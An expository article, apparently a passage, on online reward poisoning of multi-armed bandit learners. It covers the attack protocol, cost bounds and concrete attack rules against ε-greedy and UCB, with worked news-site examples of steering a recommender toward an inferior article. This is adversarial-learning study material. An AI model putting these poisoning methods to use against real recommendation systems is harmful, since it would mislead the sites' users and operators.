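# Online reward poisoning in multi-armed bandits

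## Bandit algorithms and an attacker who alters rewards

A multi-armed bandit is a decision problem in which a learner repeatedly chooses among several options, receives a reward from the one it chose, and does not see what rewards the others would have given. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", American slang for a slot machine, because a gambler facing a row of them must decide which machine to play with each coin. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) traces the problem to Thompson's 1933 work on clinical trials, where a doctor must choose a treatment for the next patient based on results from earlier patients. Websites now use bandit algorithms to choose advertisements, page layouts and news stories.

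In online reward poisoning, an attacker changes only the rewards, before they reach the bandit algorithm, until the algorithm settles on an option the attacker has chosen. Since 2018, theorists have proved that the total change to the rewards can be very small.

### Arms, rewards and noise

A news site might have three articles and room for one at the top of its front page. Whenever a visitor arrives, the site shows one article and then records a score for how much of it the visitor read. The articles are the arms (K of them in general), showing an article is a pull, the score is the reward, and the algorithm that picks the article is the learner. Each visitor is one round, and the horizon T is the number of rounds. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Shroff, 2019) uses the same example with a simpler reward of 1 for a click and 0 for no click.

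Each arm i has a true mean reward μ_i, the average score article i would get over infinitely many visitors. The learner does not know these means. In round t, it pulls arm I_t and receives that arm's mean reward plus random noise η. The noise is assumed to be sub-Gaussian with noise level σ, meaning its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Formally, E[exp(λη)] ≤ exp(σ²λ²/2) for every real number λ. The noise in any reward between 0 and 1, such as a click, satisfies this with σ = 1/2. This setting, in which the means stay fixed over time, is called a stochastic bandit.

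The learner has to balance showing the article with the best record so far against trying the others. If it always shows the current leader, an unlucky start can rule out the best article for good, since an article that nobody sees gets no new scores. If it keeps trying every article, it wastes visits on ones that have already scored poorly.

### Regret

Regret puts a number on the waste. Let μ_best be the highest of the true means. A site that showed the best article to all T visitors would collect T·μ_best on average, and regret is how far the learner falls short of that:

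R(T) = T·μ_best − E[μ_{I_1} + … + μ_{I_T}]

Here E is the expectation, an average over the noise and over any random choices the learner makes. Now sort the rounds by arm. Let N_i(T) be the number of pulls of arm i in T rounds. These counts add up to T, so T·μ_best is the sum over arms of N_i(T)·μ_best, while the learner's own total is the sum over arms of N_i(T)·μ_i. Subtract one from the other and the result is

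R(T) = Σ_i (μ_best − μ_i) · E[N_i(T)]

A gap is the difference between two arms' true means. In this formula, the two arms are the best arm and arm i. Regret is the sum, over all arms, of each arm's gap times its expected number of pulls. Suppose the three articles have true means 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, and that in 1,000 rounds the site shows them 900, 70 and 30 times. The regret is 70 × 0.1 + 30 × 0.3 = 16 points of reading score.

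Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi call this quantity the pseudo-regret, to distinguish it from regret measured against whichever arm earned the most in the actual run. Random variation in the rewards alone changes that regret by an amount of order √T, whereas a good learner can keep the pseudo-regret to order log T.

A low-regret learner is one whose regret grows more slowly than T when there is no attacker. In the pull-count form of regret, every term in the sum is at least zero, so no single term can exceed the total. For example, if the regret after 100,000 rounds is 50, an article with a gap of 0.1 has been shown at most 500 times on average. In general, if regret is of order log T, each inferior arm gets only on the order of log T pulls, and nearly all the pulls go to the arm with the highest mean reward.

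### Three learners

The attack literature concentrates on three learners. In their standard form, all three first pull each arm once, then track each arm's pull count N_i and its empirical mean, the average of the rewards received from that arm.

**ε-greedy.** In round t the learner explores with probability ε_t by pulling an arm uniformly at random. Otherwise it exploits by pulling the arm with the highest empirical mean. The exploration rate is usually ε_t = cK/t for a constant c, capped at 1 in the early rounds. With three arms and c = 100, the learner explores in about 2,000 of the first 100,000 rounds, mostly early on. Choosing c is hard. The known logarithmic regret guarantee takes c = 1/d², where d must be below the smallest gap to the best arm, and Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi report that performance degrades quickly when d is a poor estimate of that gap.

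**UCB** (upper confidence bound). This learner involves no chance at all. It gives each arm an index,

empirical mean + 3σ√(log t / N_i),

and pulls the arm with the highest one. The added term is a bonus for uncertainty, large for an arm with few pulls. Say that after 110 rounds article 1 has an empirical mean of 0.5 from 100 pulls and article 2 has 0.4 from 10 pulls, with σ = 0.1. The bonus for article 1 is 0.3 × √(4.70/100), about 0.065, and its index is 0.565. For article 2 the bonus is 0.3 × √(4.70/10), about 0.206, which gives 0.606. UCB shows article 2, the weaker-looking one. If article 2 went on scoring exactly 0.4, it would get six pulls in a row before its index dropped below that of article 1.

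The factor 3 comes from a general recipe in Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi's survey, where the bonus for sub-Gaussian rewards is σ√(2a·log t / N_i) for some constant a above 2; setting a = 4.5 gives the rule above. Their proof that UCB has low regret is short enough to sketch. When UCB pulls an inferior arm i, at least one of these must be true:

- the index of the best arm lies below its own true mean;
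- the empirical mean of arm i exceeds its true mean by more than the bonus;
- arm i has had fewer than 36σ² log T / gap² pulls.

If all three conditions were false, the index of arm i could not reach that of the best arm. Each of the two estimation errors has probability at most 1/t^3.5 in round t, so together they add only a couple of pulls over the whole run. The remaining condition, on the pull count, allows about 415 pulls of the inferior arm when σ = 0.1, the gap is 0.1 and there are 100,000 rounds.

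**Thompson sampling** is the oldest of the three and, according to *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), the first bandit algorithm in the literature. *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (Agrawal and Goyal, 2012) describes the idea as playing each arm with the probability that it is the best one, given the data so far and a simple starting assumption about the means. For clicks, the learner draws a number for each arm from a Beta distribution with parameters (clicks + 1, non-clicks + 1) and pulls the arm with the largest draw. For general rewards, it does the same with a normal distribution, N(empirical mean, 1/N_i), where 1/N_i is the variance. An arm with few pulls has a wide distribution, so it is sometimes pulled even if its average is poor. Agrawal and Goyal proved that the click version has logarithmic regret with the best possible constant.

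Papers define the normal version differently, and the differences can have a large effect. *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) and *Beyond Reward Suppression* (2026) use the variance 1/N_i, while Liu and Shroff scale it by the noise variance, to σ²/N_i. With the two articles from the UCB example, the learner shows article 2 with probability of about 38% under 1/N_i and about 0.13% under σ²/N_i with σ = 0.1. *Robust Thompson Sampling Algorithms Against Reward Poisoning Attacks* (Xu, Wang and Singh, 2024) starts from a normal prior, which replaces N_i with N_i + 1 and makes the opening round of pulls unnecessary.

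All three rules depend on the rewards only through the averages. Whoever can shift those averages can steer the learner.

### The attack protocol

The standard model of the attack comes from *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018). An attacker sits between the environment and the learner, and each round runs as follows.

1. The learner pulls an arm I_t.
2. The environment produces the clean reward r_t⁰.
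3. The attacker sees both the arm and the clean reward, and picks a number α_t.
4. The learner receives only the poisoned reward r_t = r_t⁰ − α_t and updates its averages with it.

A positive α_t lowers the reward, a negative one raises it, and α_t = 0 leaves it unchanged. The learner is unaware of the attacker. Jun and colleagues had in mind large industrial systems in which separate modules choose the arm, collect the reward and update the policy. An attacker could alter the reward when the system matches it to its arm or when it sends the pair to the updating module. On a news site, the attacker could steer readers with particular political views towards particular stories, or keep an important story off the page.

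The attack is online because the attacker must decide on each change as the reward arrives. In the offline variant, which Liu and Shroff also study, the site updates its algorithm only at night, and the attacker edits the whole day's log at once.

The attacker wants the learner to pull a target arm, numbered K, whose true mean is below that of the best arm. In the example, this is article 3, with a mean of 0.2. For attacks, the useful gap is between an arm's mean and the target's, so Δ_i here stands for μ_i − μ_K. Articles 1 and 2 have Δ_1 = 0.3 and Δ_2 = 0.2.

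The attack cost is the sum of the absolute changes, |α_1| + … + |α_T|. Lowering one score by 0.3 and raising another by 0.1 has a cost of 0.4. Some papers on related problems measure cost differently. Liu and Shroff, for instance, use the square root of the sum of squared changes for their offline attacks. An attack is successful if the learner pulls the target arm in T − o(T) rounds at a cost of o(T), where o(T) stands for any quantity whose share of T shrinks to zero as T grows. The definition limits cost because an attacker could otherwise rewrite every reward. It also requires nearly all pulls to go to the target arm, since a low-cost attack that succeeds in only half the rounds does not give the attacker control of the site.

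Jun and colleagues assume that the attacker sees every past and present pull and clean reward, and knows the noise level σ but not the true means. Most of the difficulty comes from not knowing the means. An attacker who knew them could subtract 0.4 from every score of article 1 and 0.3 from every score of article 2. Both would then average 0.1 in the learner's records, article 3 would look best at 0.2, and any low-regret learner would eventually choose it in most rounds. A real attacker has to estimate how much to subtract from the same noisy scores the learner collects. A wrong estimate either changes the scores more than necessary or leaves another arm ahead of the target.

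Regret is always calculated from the clean rewards, since those are what the visitors experienced. A successful attack therefore makes regret grow in proportion to T. If the site shows article 3 in nearly all of 100,000 rounds, it loses 0.3 points per visitor in those rounds, or close to 30,000 points in total.

### Strong and weak adversaries

A strong adversary changes the reward after seeing which arm the learner pulled, while a weak adversary must choose a change for each arm before the pull.

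Jun and colleagues model a strong attacker. The weak model comes from Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*. Their adversary knows the whole history, the clean rewards of all arms in the current round, and the probability that the learner will choose each arm, but not which arm it will choose. The corruption in a round is the largest change to any arm's reward, whichever arm the learner then pulls.

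A strong adversary can need far less corruption than a weak one. Suppose that in 1,000 rounds the learner shows articles 1 and 2 only 20 times each, and that the adversary wants to lower their scores by 0.4 and 0.3. A strong adversary changes scores only in those 40 rounds, for a total of 20 × 0.4 + 20 × 0.3 = 14. A weak one has to set its changes in every round before it knows which article will be shown, so its total, counting the largest change in each round, is 0.4 × 1,000 = 400. This is why a defence that holds against weak adversaries can fail against strong ones. *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2024) shows that the two models are equivalent to a single adversary under two measures of corruption, one that counts the change to the pulled arm and another that counts the largest change to any arm.

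An attacker that sees the chosen arm before altering the reward has an advantage over one that must act before the pull only when the learner randomizes its choices. UCB is deterministic, so anyone who knows the rule and the past rewards can predict the next arm, and an attacker that acts before the pull is at no disadvantage. Against ε-greedy or Thompson sampling, that attacker has to guess. Xu and colleagues argue that the stronger attacker, which sees the arm first, is more realistic, because a malicious user of a recommendation system sees the recommendation before giving false feedback.

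Timing also affects how much it matters whether regret is defined with clean rewards, as here, or with poisoned ones, as some authors have done. In the setting of *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2024), where the adversary commits before the pull and its changes total at most C, the two versions of regret differ by at most 2C, so the choice matters little. This guarantee no longer holds with a strong attacker whose changes are counted only on pulled arms. In the news example, the attacker's changes total 14, and the learner does very well by the poisoned scores because article 3 is the best arm in its records, but by the clean scores it loses 0.3 on almost every visitor.

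### Changing rewards and false reports

The "adversarial bandit" is an older problem that is easy to confuse with reward poisoning. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi introduce it as a rigged casino. In every round, the owner sets each machine's payout between 0 and 1, as maliciously as he likes, at the same moment as the gambler chooses a machine. The machines have no fixed mean payouts, and regret compares the gambler's winnings with those of the best single machine over the whole run. Any deterministic gambler can lose badly because the owner can predict each move. Randomised algorithms do well. The standard one, Exp3, gives each arm a probability that shrinks exponentially with its estimated losses. If the owner fixes the payouts in advance, Exp3's expected regret over T rounds with K arms is at most √(2TK ln K), or about 812 for three arms and 100,000 rounds.

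Exp3 tolerates rewards chosen by an adversary, but that does not mean it can withstand poisoned rewards. As Jun and colleagues point out, the payouts in the rigged casino are real. The gambler keeps whatever the machine pays and wants to maximise that amount, whereas a poisoned reward is a false report of the payment.

If readers of the news site lose interest in article 1, its scores might drop from 0.5 to 0.1. The learner would receive the same numbers if readers liked the article as much as ever but an attacker subtracted 0.4 from each score. The learner should move away from article 1 only in the first case. A guarantee about regret on the received scores also applies to the true scores only in that case. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) gives attacks that force this family of algorithms to pull the target arm in T − o(T) rounds.

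Some recent models of linear bandits, where an arm's mean reward is a weighted sum of its known features, include both kinds of change. In *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026), the hidden weights can change from round to round, changing the arms' true mean rewards, and a strong adversary then corrupts the reward that the learner observes. The model reduces to poisoning of a stochastic bandit when the weights are fixed, and to an adversarial bandit with noisy rewards when the corruption budget is zero. Liu and colleagues study a similar model and define regret using the changing weights but not the corruption.

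## The first attack: making ε-greedy prefer an inferior arm

Jun and colleagues designed the first reward-poisoning attacks on stochastic bandits, one for ε-greedy and one for UCB. As a baseline, they worked out how much an attacker who knew the arms' true means would need to change the rewards.

### An attacker who knows the true means

In this "oracle" attack, the attacker never changes the target arm's rewards. When the learner pulls any other arm i, the attacker lowers the reward by that arm's gap plus a small margin ξ:

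α_t = max(Δ_i + ξ, 0)

The maximum with zero covers arms whose means already lie more than ξ below the target's. The attacker leaves those alone.

Subtracting a fixed amount from an arm's rewards shifts its mean and leaves its noise unchanged. The learner therefore still faces an ordinary stochastic bandit, but the target is now the best arm by at least ξ. If the learner's regret in this altered problem is at most G·log T for some constant G, it makes at most (G/ξ)·log T non-target pulls on average, because each one adds at least ξ to the regret. It pulls the target in all other rounds. The attacker changes rewards only on non-target pulls, by at most Δ_i + ξ each time for an arm i that needs lowering. The total change is therefore also of order log T, and it is smaller when the learner stops pulling low-reward arms sooner.

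On the news site, with true means 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2 and article 3 as the target, a margin of ξ = 0.1 means subtracting 0.4 from article 1's scores and 0.3 from article 2's. UCB with σ = 0.1 then pulls each of them at most about 415 times in 100,000 rounds, so the attacker subtracts at most about 415 × 0.7 = 290 points in total. Doubling the margin to 0.2 means subtracting more on each pull, but it cuts the number of pulls to a quarter because UCB's pull count shrinks with the square of the gap, and the bound falls to about 93 points. Jun and colleagues calculate that the best margin against such a learner, if the attacker knows T in advance, is of order √log T, which reduces the total change to the scores to order K√log T. A wider margin does not help in the same way against ε-greedy, which keeps exploring every arm on a fixed schedule however badly the arm has scored.

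### Lowering rivals or raising the target

The attacker could instead leave the rivals alone and raise the target's rewards above theirs, but this requires a far larger total change to the rewards. A successful attack makes the learner pull the target in nearly every round, and the attacker would have to raise the reward each time. On the news site, raising article 3's average reward to 0.1 above article 1's takes 0.4 points per visitor, or nearly 40,000 points over 100,000 visitors.

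A large one-off boost to the target arm's rewards does not solve the problem, because later unpoisoned rewards dilute it. Adding a total of C to the target's rewards raises its average by C/N after N pulls of that arm, which is less than the gap to the best arm once N exceeds C divided by that gap. Lowering a rival's rewards lasts longer, because an arm with a low average gets few pulls and therefore few unpoisoned rewards to raise it again.

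*The Intrinsic Robustness of Stochastic Bandits to Strategic Manipulation* (Feng, Parkes and Xu, 2019) formalizes this asymmetry. In its model, each arm is a business, such as a restaurant on a review site, that can alter its own rewards to be recommended more often, for instance by giving customers discounts. The arms' budgets add up to C, and nobody can lower the best arm's rewards. The regret of UCB, ε-greedy and Thompson sampling is then at most of order max(C, K log T), whatever strategy the arms use. The arms can therefore cause regret proportional to T only if their total budget also grows in proportion to T. For UCB, the paper bounds the expected number of pulls of a manipulated arm by roughly three times its budget divided by its gap to the best arm, once the budget is large. If article 3 could add 1,000 points in total to its own scores, UCB would show it at most about 10,000 times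 in 100,000 rounds.

The result also covers a single attacker who can alter the rewards of every arm except the best one, or who can raise but not lower the best arm's rewards. Attacks that change rewards by only a small total amount depend, for these learners, on being able to lower the best arm's rewards. A seller who can only inflate their own ratings cannot do this, but one who can also post bad reviews of a better rival can.

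### One reduction for every arm

An attacker who does not know the gaps might subtract a constant A from every reward from a non-target arm. Jun and colleagues prove that this constant attack succeeds against a learner with logarithmic regret exactly when A is larger than the largest gap, and that the total amount it subtracts is then of order A·log T.

On the news site the largest gap is 0.3. With A = 0.35, the poisoned means of articles 1 and 2 are 0.15 and 0.05, both below article 3's 0.2, and the attack works. With A = 0.25, article 1 still has a poisoned mean of 0.25, so the learner keeps showing it. The attacker then subtracts 0.25 on almost every visit, close to 25,000 points over 100,000 rounds, without making the learner prefer article 3. Jun and colleagues made the same comparison with two arms with means 1 and 0 and σ = 0.1, for 10,000 rounds, against both ε-greedy and UCB. With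 A = 1.2, the learners pulled the target in nearly every round. With A = 0.8, which is below the gap, arm 1 has a poisoned mean of 0.2, still above the target's mean of 0.

A very large A avoids the risk of failure but changes rewards more than necessary on arms with small gaps. Liu and Shroff reduce this excess by letting the attacker choose a separate constant for each arm, but each constant still has to exceed that arm's gap. The attacker doesn't need to guess the gaps if rewards have a known lower bound. *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2021) assumes rewards between 0 and 1 and has the attacker replace every non-target reward with 0. Any target with a positive mean then looks best. The paper's bound on the attack cost grows as the target's mean approaches zero, because that mean is the target's lead over the other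 arms.

### The attack on ε-greedy

Without a floor, the attacker has to work from the rewards it observes. In Jun and colleagues' attack, the attacker compares each rival arm's poisoned average with the target arm's average and lowers the rival's newest reward just enough to keep its average safely below the target's. This avoids having to estimate the gaps.

How far behind is safe depends on how much an average can mislead. For N rewards from one arm, they define the confidence width

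β(N) = √( (2σ²/N) · log(π²KN² / 3δ) ),

where δ is a small failure probability that the attacker chooses. The width shrinks as N grows. With two arms, σ = 0.1 and δ = 0.025, β is about 0.33 after one pull, 0.054 after 100 pulls and 0.007 after 10,000.

Let m_i(t) be the poisoned average of arm i after round t, which is the average the learner sees, and N_i(t) its number of pulls. The target's average m_K(t) is always clean, because the attacker never alters the target's rewards. Jun and colleagues assume, for convenience, that the learner pulls the target first, so that there is an average to compare with from the start. Whenever the learner pulls a non-target arm i, the attacker makes sure that afterwards

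m_i(t) ≤ m_K(t) − 2β(N_K(t)).

The right-hand side is a ceiling on the rival's average. To find the smallest change that respects it, the attacker works with totals. Before the attack, the arm's total is N_i(t−1)·m_i(t−1) plus the new clean reward r_t⁰. The highest total the ceiling allows is N_i(t) times the ceiling. The attacker subtracts the difference if it is positive, and otherwise does nothing:

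α_t = max{ 0, N_i(t−1)·m_i(t−1) + r_t⁰ − N_i(t)·(m_K(t) − 2β(N_K(t))) }

Suppose arm i has a poisoned average of −0.5 after three pulls, and its next clean reward is 1.0. The target's average is 0 and 2β is 0.4, so the ceiling is −0.4 and the highest allowed total over four pulls is 4 × (−0.4) = −1.6. Without further poisoning, the arm's total would be 3 × (−0.5) + 1.0 = −0.5. The attacker therefore subtracts 1.1, and the learner receives −0.1. The new average is −1.6/4 = −0.4, exactly at the ceiling.

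The learner's poisoned reward of −0.1 is above the ceiling here because the earlier average of −0.5 was lower than it needed to be. Earlier averages are often too low, since the ceiling rises as the target is pulled more and 2β shrinks. In a problem with two arms, a gap of 0.1 and σ = 0.1, the first attack on arm 1 has to be large because the target has only one pull and 2β is 0.67. If both arms return rewards equal to their means, the attacker subtracts about 0.77. By the time the target has had 100 pulls, 2β is down to 0.11. If the learner then tries arm 1 again, the arm's total is −0.67 + 0.1 = −0.57, well under the allowed total of −0.22 for two pulls, and the attacker can leave the reward unchanged.

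The attacker needs to know K and σ, but not the exploration schedule ε_t. It must also be able to report any number as a reward. On the news site, with three arms and δ = 0.05, the ceiling for articles 1 and 2 just after the first visitor would be about 0.2 − 0.65 = −0.45, but a visitor cannot read a negative amount of an article. Jun and colleagues acknowledge that bounded or discrete rewards call for a new analysis, and Zeng and colleagues criticise early attacks for relying on unbounded changes made round by round.

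### Why the target stays ahead

The proof has three parts. The first shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the clean average of every arm stays within β of its true mean in every round. The error β(N) is chosen so that Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average strays from its mean, gives a failure probability of at most 6δ/(π²KN²) for one arm after N pulls. The sum of 1/N² over all N is π²/6, so the failure probabilities over every pull count and all K arms add up to at most δ.

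Induction then shows that the target has the highest average at the end of every round, so the learner pulls it whenever it exploits, that is, whenever it chooses by average. The target could lose its lead only if its average fell after the attacker last adjusted a rival. Let t′ be the last round in which the learner pulled rival i. The attacker left the rival's average at least 2β(N_K(t′)) below the target's, and the rival's average has not changed since. At t′ the target's average was at most β(N_K(t′)) above its true mean. At a later round t it is at most β(N_K(t)) below its true mean, and β(N_K(t)) is smaller than β(N_K(t′)) because the target has more pulls. The target's average has therefore fallen by less than 2β(N_K(t′)), so it is still above the rival's.

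With the two-arm numbers above, suppose the target's true mean is 0 but its average after 100 pulls is 0.05. The attacker keeps arm 1's average at or below 0.05 − 0.109 = −0.059. The target's average can later fall to about −0.054 but no lower, so it stays just ahead of arm 1's. A ceiling only one β below the target's average would have been too high.

After pulling each arm once at the start, the learner now pulls a rival only when it explores. The expected number of exploration pulls per arm is the sum of ε_t/K over the rounds, which is about c·log T when ε_t = cK/t. By a concentration inequality, the actual count is rarely much higher.

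### The cost

Whenever the attacker has just changed a reward of arm i, that arm's average sits exactly at the ceiling. The total amount subtracted from the arm so far is therefore its number of pulls times the distance between its clean average and the ceiling. The clean average is at most μ_i + β(N_i), and the target's average is at least μ_K − β(N_K). Adding the 2β(N_K) that separates the ceiling from the target's average gives

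total change to arm i ≤ N_i · (Δ_i + β(N_i) + 3β(N_K)),

with Δ_i counted as zero for arms already worse than the target. The average change per pull approaches the gap itself as both confidence widths shrink. The attacker ends up paying roughly what the oracle would pay with a tiny margin, without ever having known the gap.

Summing over arms and putting in c·log T for the number of pulls, Jun and colleagues find that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the cost is of order

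(Δ_1 + … + Δ_{K−1})·log T + σK√log T,

ignoring log log T factors. The gaps account for the first term. The second is the price of noise: N·β(N) grows roughly like σ√N, and N is of order log T. For long enough horizons the gaps dominate.

On the news site, with c = 100, σ = 0.1 and 100,000 rounds, the learner explores each article about 680 times. Lowering article 1 by 0.3 and article 2 by 0.2 each time changes the scores by about 340 points in total, and the final confidence widths add fewer than 10 more. With δ = 0.05, the theorem guarantees a total change below about 430 points with probability 90%. The learner shows article 3 to more than 98,000 visitors and loses about 29,700 points of reading score.

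### A lower bound for ε-greedy

No attacker could do much better than Jun and colleagues' attack. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses* (Zuo, 2020) considers two arms with Gaussian rewards and a gap of Δ, where the target is the worse arm and the learner explores with probability 2c/t. For large enough T, if the attacker's changes to the rewards total no more than c·Δ·log T/6 in absolute value, the attack fails with probability at least 0.8, because the learner pulls the better arm more than T/4 times. The leading term in the total for Jun and colleagues' attack is c·Δ·log T, about six times this bound, so the two agree up to a constant factor.

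The proof assumes that the learner pulled the target in at least three quarters of the rounds, and derives a lower bound on how much the attacker must have changed the rewards in total. With high probability, exploration alone gives each arm between 0.5c·log T and 2c·log T pulls. That is too few to account for three quarters of the rounds, so at some point in the second half of the run the learner must have chosen the target because its poisoned average was higher than the better arm's. By then the better arm had at least 0.5c·log T forced pulls, and both arms' clean averages were close to their true means. Closing a gap of Δ over that many rewards takes a total change of at least 0.5c·log T times the difference between Δ and an allowance for estimation error. For large T the allowance is less than two thirds of Δ, so the total change is at least c·Δ·log T/6.

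The bound depends on ε-greedy exploring without regard to the arms' past rewards. It keeps trying the better arm on schedule however badly that arm appears to perform, and the attacker has to cancel the reward from each try. UCB and Thompson sampling try an arm less often the worse its past rewards are, which allows the attacks in the next section to change the rewards by less in total.

If the learner explored more, the attacker would have to change the rewards by a larger total amount, but the learner's own regret would also grow. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, point out that a constant exploration probability makes regret grow in proportion to T even without an attacker. A rate of order 1/t gives logarithmic regret, because 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/T grows like log T. The total change the attacker must make grows with the same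 sum. With two arms, ε-greedy normally loses Δ each time it explores the inferior arm, and during an attack, the attacker must change the reward by about Δ each time ε-greedy explores the better one.

### Simulations

Jun and colleagues tested the attack on two arms with normally distributed rewards. Arm 2, the target, had mean 0, and arm 1 had a positive mean, which was therefore the gap between the two arms. The learner explored with probability 1/t in round t, and δ was 0.025. The experiment consisted of 1,000 trials of 100,000 rounds each.

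With σ fixed at 0.1, the average attack cost grew in proportion to log t, and more steeply for larger gaps. A second experiment fixed the gap at 1 and varied σ, to test whether the noise term, which grows like √log t, becomes small relative to the log t term as the theory predicts. On a plot of log cost against log log t, growth like √log t appears as a line of slope 1/2 and growth like log t as a line of slope 1. All the curves eventually approached slope 1, though those with larger σ took longer.

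In the most striking comparison, the gap between the arms was 0.1 and σ was 0.1. After 10,000 rounds, the learner had pulled the target 9,994 times under attack and 6 times without it. Each pull of the target adds 0.1 to the regret, so the regret is about 1,000 with the attack and 0.6 without. The learner pulls the arm that looks worse once at the start and then only when it explores, which at this exploration rate comes to about five pulls in 10,000 rounds. The attack makes the better arm look worse, so the learner rarely pulls it. By the formula for α_t, the attacker changes the rewards from those few pulls by about one point in total, mostly in the first rounds.

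That cost is so low partly because the simulated learner explored very little. Its exploration rate of 1/t corresponds to c = 0.5, while the logarithmic regret guarantee for ε-greedy requires a c of at least 100 when the gap is 0.1. With c = 100, the learner would explore arm 1 about 490 times in 10,000 rounds, and the attack would cost about 56 points. The regret would be about 950 with the attack and 49 without. The attack would still succeed, but the learner would incur about 17 points of regret per point of attack cost, compared with closer to 1,000 in the simulation.

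Liu and Shroff repeated the experiment with the same exploration rate, over 100,000 rounds and a range of gaps, to compare this attack with their own, which doesn't require knowing which algorithm the learner runs. Against ε-greedy, the attack that Jun and colleagues designed for that learner needed only slightly less total change to the rewards.

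## Cheaper attacks on UCB and Thompson sampling

UCB and Thompson sampling, unlike ε-greedy, use an arm's past rewards to decide how soon to try it again. If the attacker lowers an arm's first reward enough, these learners may not return to it for millions of rounds, and the attacker doesn't need to change any rewards in the meantime.

### How long UCB stays away from an arm

UCB adds a bonus of 3σ√(log t / N_i) to each arm's average, where N_i is the number of times the arm has been pulled. Between pulls, an arm's bonus grows only through log t. For an arm with one pull and σ = 0.1, the bonus is about 0.64 in round 100, 0.91 in round 10,000 and 1.11 in round 1,000,000.

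Suppose UCB has pulled the target in nearly every round, so the target's bonus is close to zero, and a rival pulled once has an average D below the target's. UCB pulls the rival again only when the rival's bonus, 3σ√(log t), exceeds D, which happens around round exp((D/3σ)²). With σ = 0.1, that is about round 8,000 for D = 0.9, round 9 million for D = 1.2, and round 72 billion for D = 1.5.

This is sensible when the rewards are genuine. A normally distributed reward with σ = 0.1 falls 1.1 below its mean less than once in 10²⁷ draws, so an arm that really scored that far below the target is almost certainly worse. UCB has low regret because it stops pulling such arms.

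Zuo (2020) points out in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* that an attacker who knows the horizon T needs to change only one reward from each non-target arm. In the opening rounds, when UCB pulls each arm once, the attacker lowers each of these rewards to 3σ√(log T) below the target's, plus a safety margin of a few σ. The margin is needed because the target's average so far rests on a single noisy reward and may fall later. For example, if the target's true mean is 0, the other arm's is 1, σ = 0.1 and T is a million, the attacker subtracts 1 to close the gap, 1.1 to outweigh UCB's exploration bonus and about 0.6 for safety, or 2.7 in total. With high probability, UCB then pulls the target in every remaining round.

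It would cost more to let the learner try the rival several times. After N pulls, the rival's bonus is smaller by a factor of √N, but the attacker has to lower N rewards. Leaving out the safety margin, the total is

N · (Δ + 3σ√(log T / N)) = N·Δ + 3σ√(N log T),

where Δ is the gap. Both terms increase with N. In the example, the total is 2.1 for one pull and about 111 for 100 pulls.

### The 2018 attack with a fixed margin

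Jun and colleagues had already designed an attack on UCB that can run without a known horizon. It resembles their attack on ε-greedy, with an extra margin Δ₀ that the attacker chooses. The attacker leaves the opening K rounds alone. After that, whenever UCB pulls a non-target arm i, the attacker lowers the reward by the smallest amount that ensures

m_i(t) ≤ m_K(t−1) − 2β(N_K(t−1)) − Δ₀.

The poisoned average m_i and the confidence width β are the same as in the ε-greedy attack. That attack only had to keep the rival's average below the target's. UCB adds a bonus to each average, so the gap between them has to be larger.

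The margin determines how many times UCB can pull the rival. The term 2β covers any later fall in the target's average, by the same argument as in the ε-greedy proof, so the rival stays at least Δ₀ behind after each attacked pull. UCB can pull it again only if its bonus is larger than Δ₀:

3σ√(log t / N_i) > Δ₀, which means N_i < 9σ² log t / Δ₀².

Jun and colleagues conclude that UCB pulls each non-target arm at most 2 + 9σ² log T / Δ₀² times, and they show that the total change to arm i is at most N_i · (Δ_i + Δ₀ + 4β(N_i)). As in the oracle attack, a wider margin Δ₀ means fewer pulls but a larger change per pull. The table below shows this for σ = 0.1, a gap of 1 and a million rounds, leaving out the β term.

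| Margin Δ₀ | Most pulls of the better arm | Total change, without the noise term |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 126 | 139 |
| 0.2 | 33 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 1.1 | 3 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 2 | 8 |

With a margin of about σ, the attack cost is of order (Δ_1 + … + Δ_{K−1})·log T + σK log T. This is slightly worse than against ε-greedy, where the noise term grows only as √log T. If the attacker knows T, it can set the margin to a multiple of σ√log T, which reduces the number of non-target pulls to a constant. The cost is then of order Kσ√log T, ignoring log log T factors, plus a contribution from the gaps that does not grow with T. A much wider margin only adds to the cost, because it does not reduce the number of non-target pulls any further.

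An attacker who doesn't know T cannot set the margin this way. Any fixed margin that works well for a million rounds is too narrow for a long enough run, because the number of pulls keeps growing as log T. Jun and colleagues left open whether a single attack could achieve the √log T cost for every T.

Their simulations used two arms with normally distributed rewards, 10 million rounds and 100 trials. With σ fixed at 0.1, wider margins lowered the attack cost. The cost changed most near the beginning of the run and rose slowly afterward. UCB pulled the target in all but 2 of the 10 million rounds under attack, and in only 156 rounds without it. One of the two pulls of the better arm was the opening pull, which the attacker leaves alone. So few pulls are possible partly because the safety term 2β acts as additional margin and is large at the start, about 0.62 after one pull of the target with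 σ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05.

### A margin that grows with each pull

Zuo's attack settles the question that Jun and colleagues left open. The attacker replaces the fixed margin with one that grows exponentially in the number of times UCB has pulled the rival:

m_i(t) ≤ m_K(t) − 2β(N_K(t)) − 3σ·exp(N_i(t)).

N_i includes the current pull. The attacker applies the rule from the opening rounds onward, and Zuo assumes for convenience that UCB pulls the target first. With σ = 0.1, the margin is 0.82 after the rival's first pull, 2.2 after the second and 6.0 after the third.

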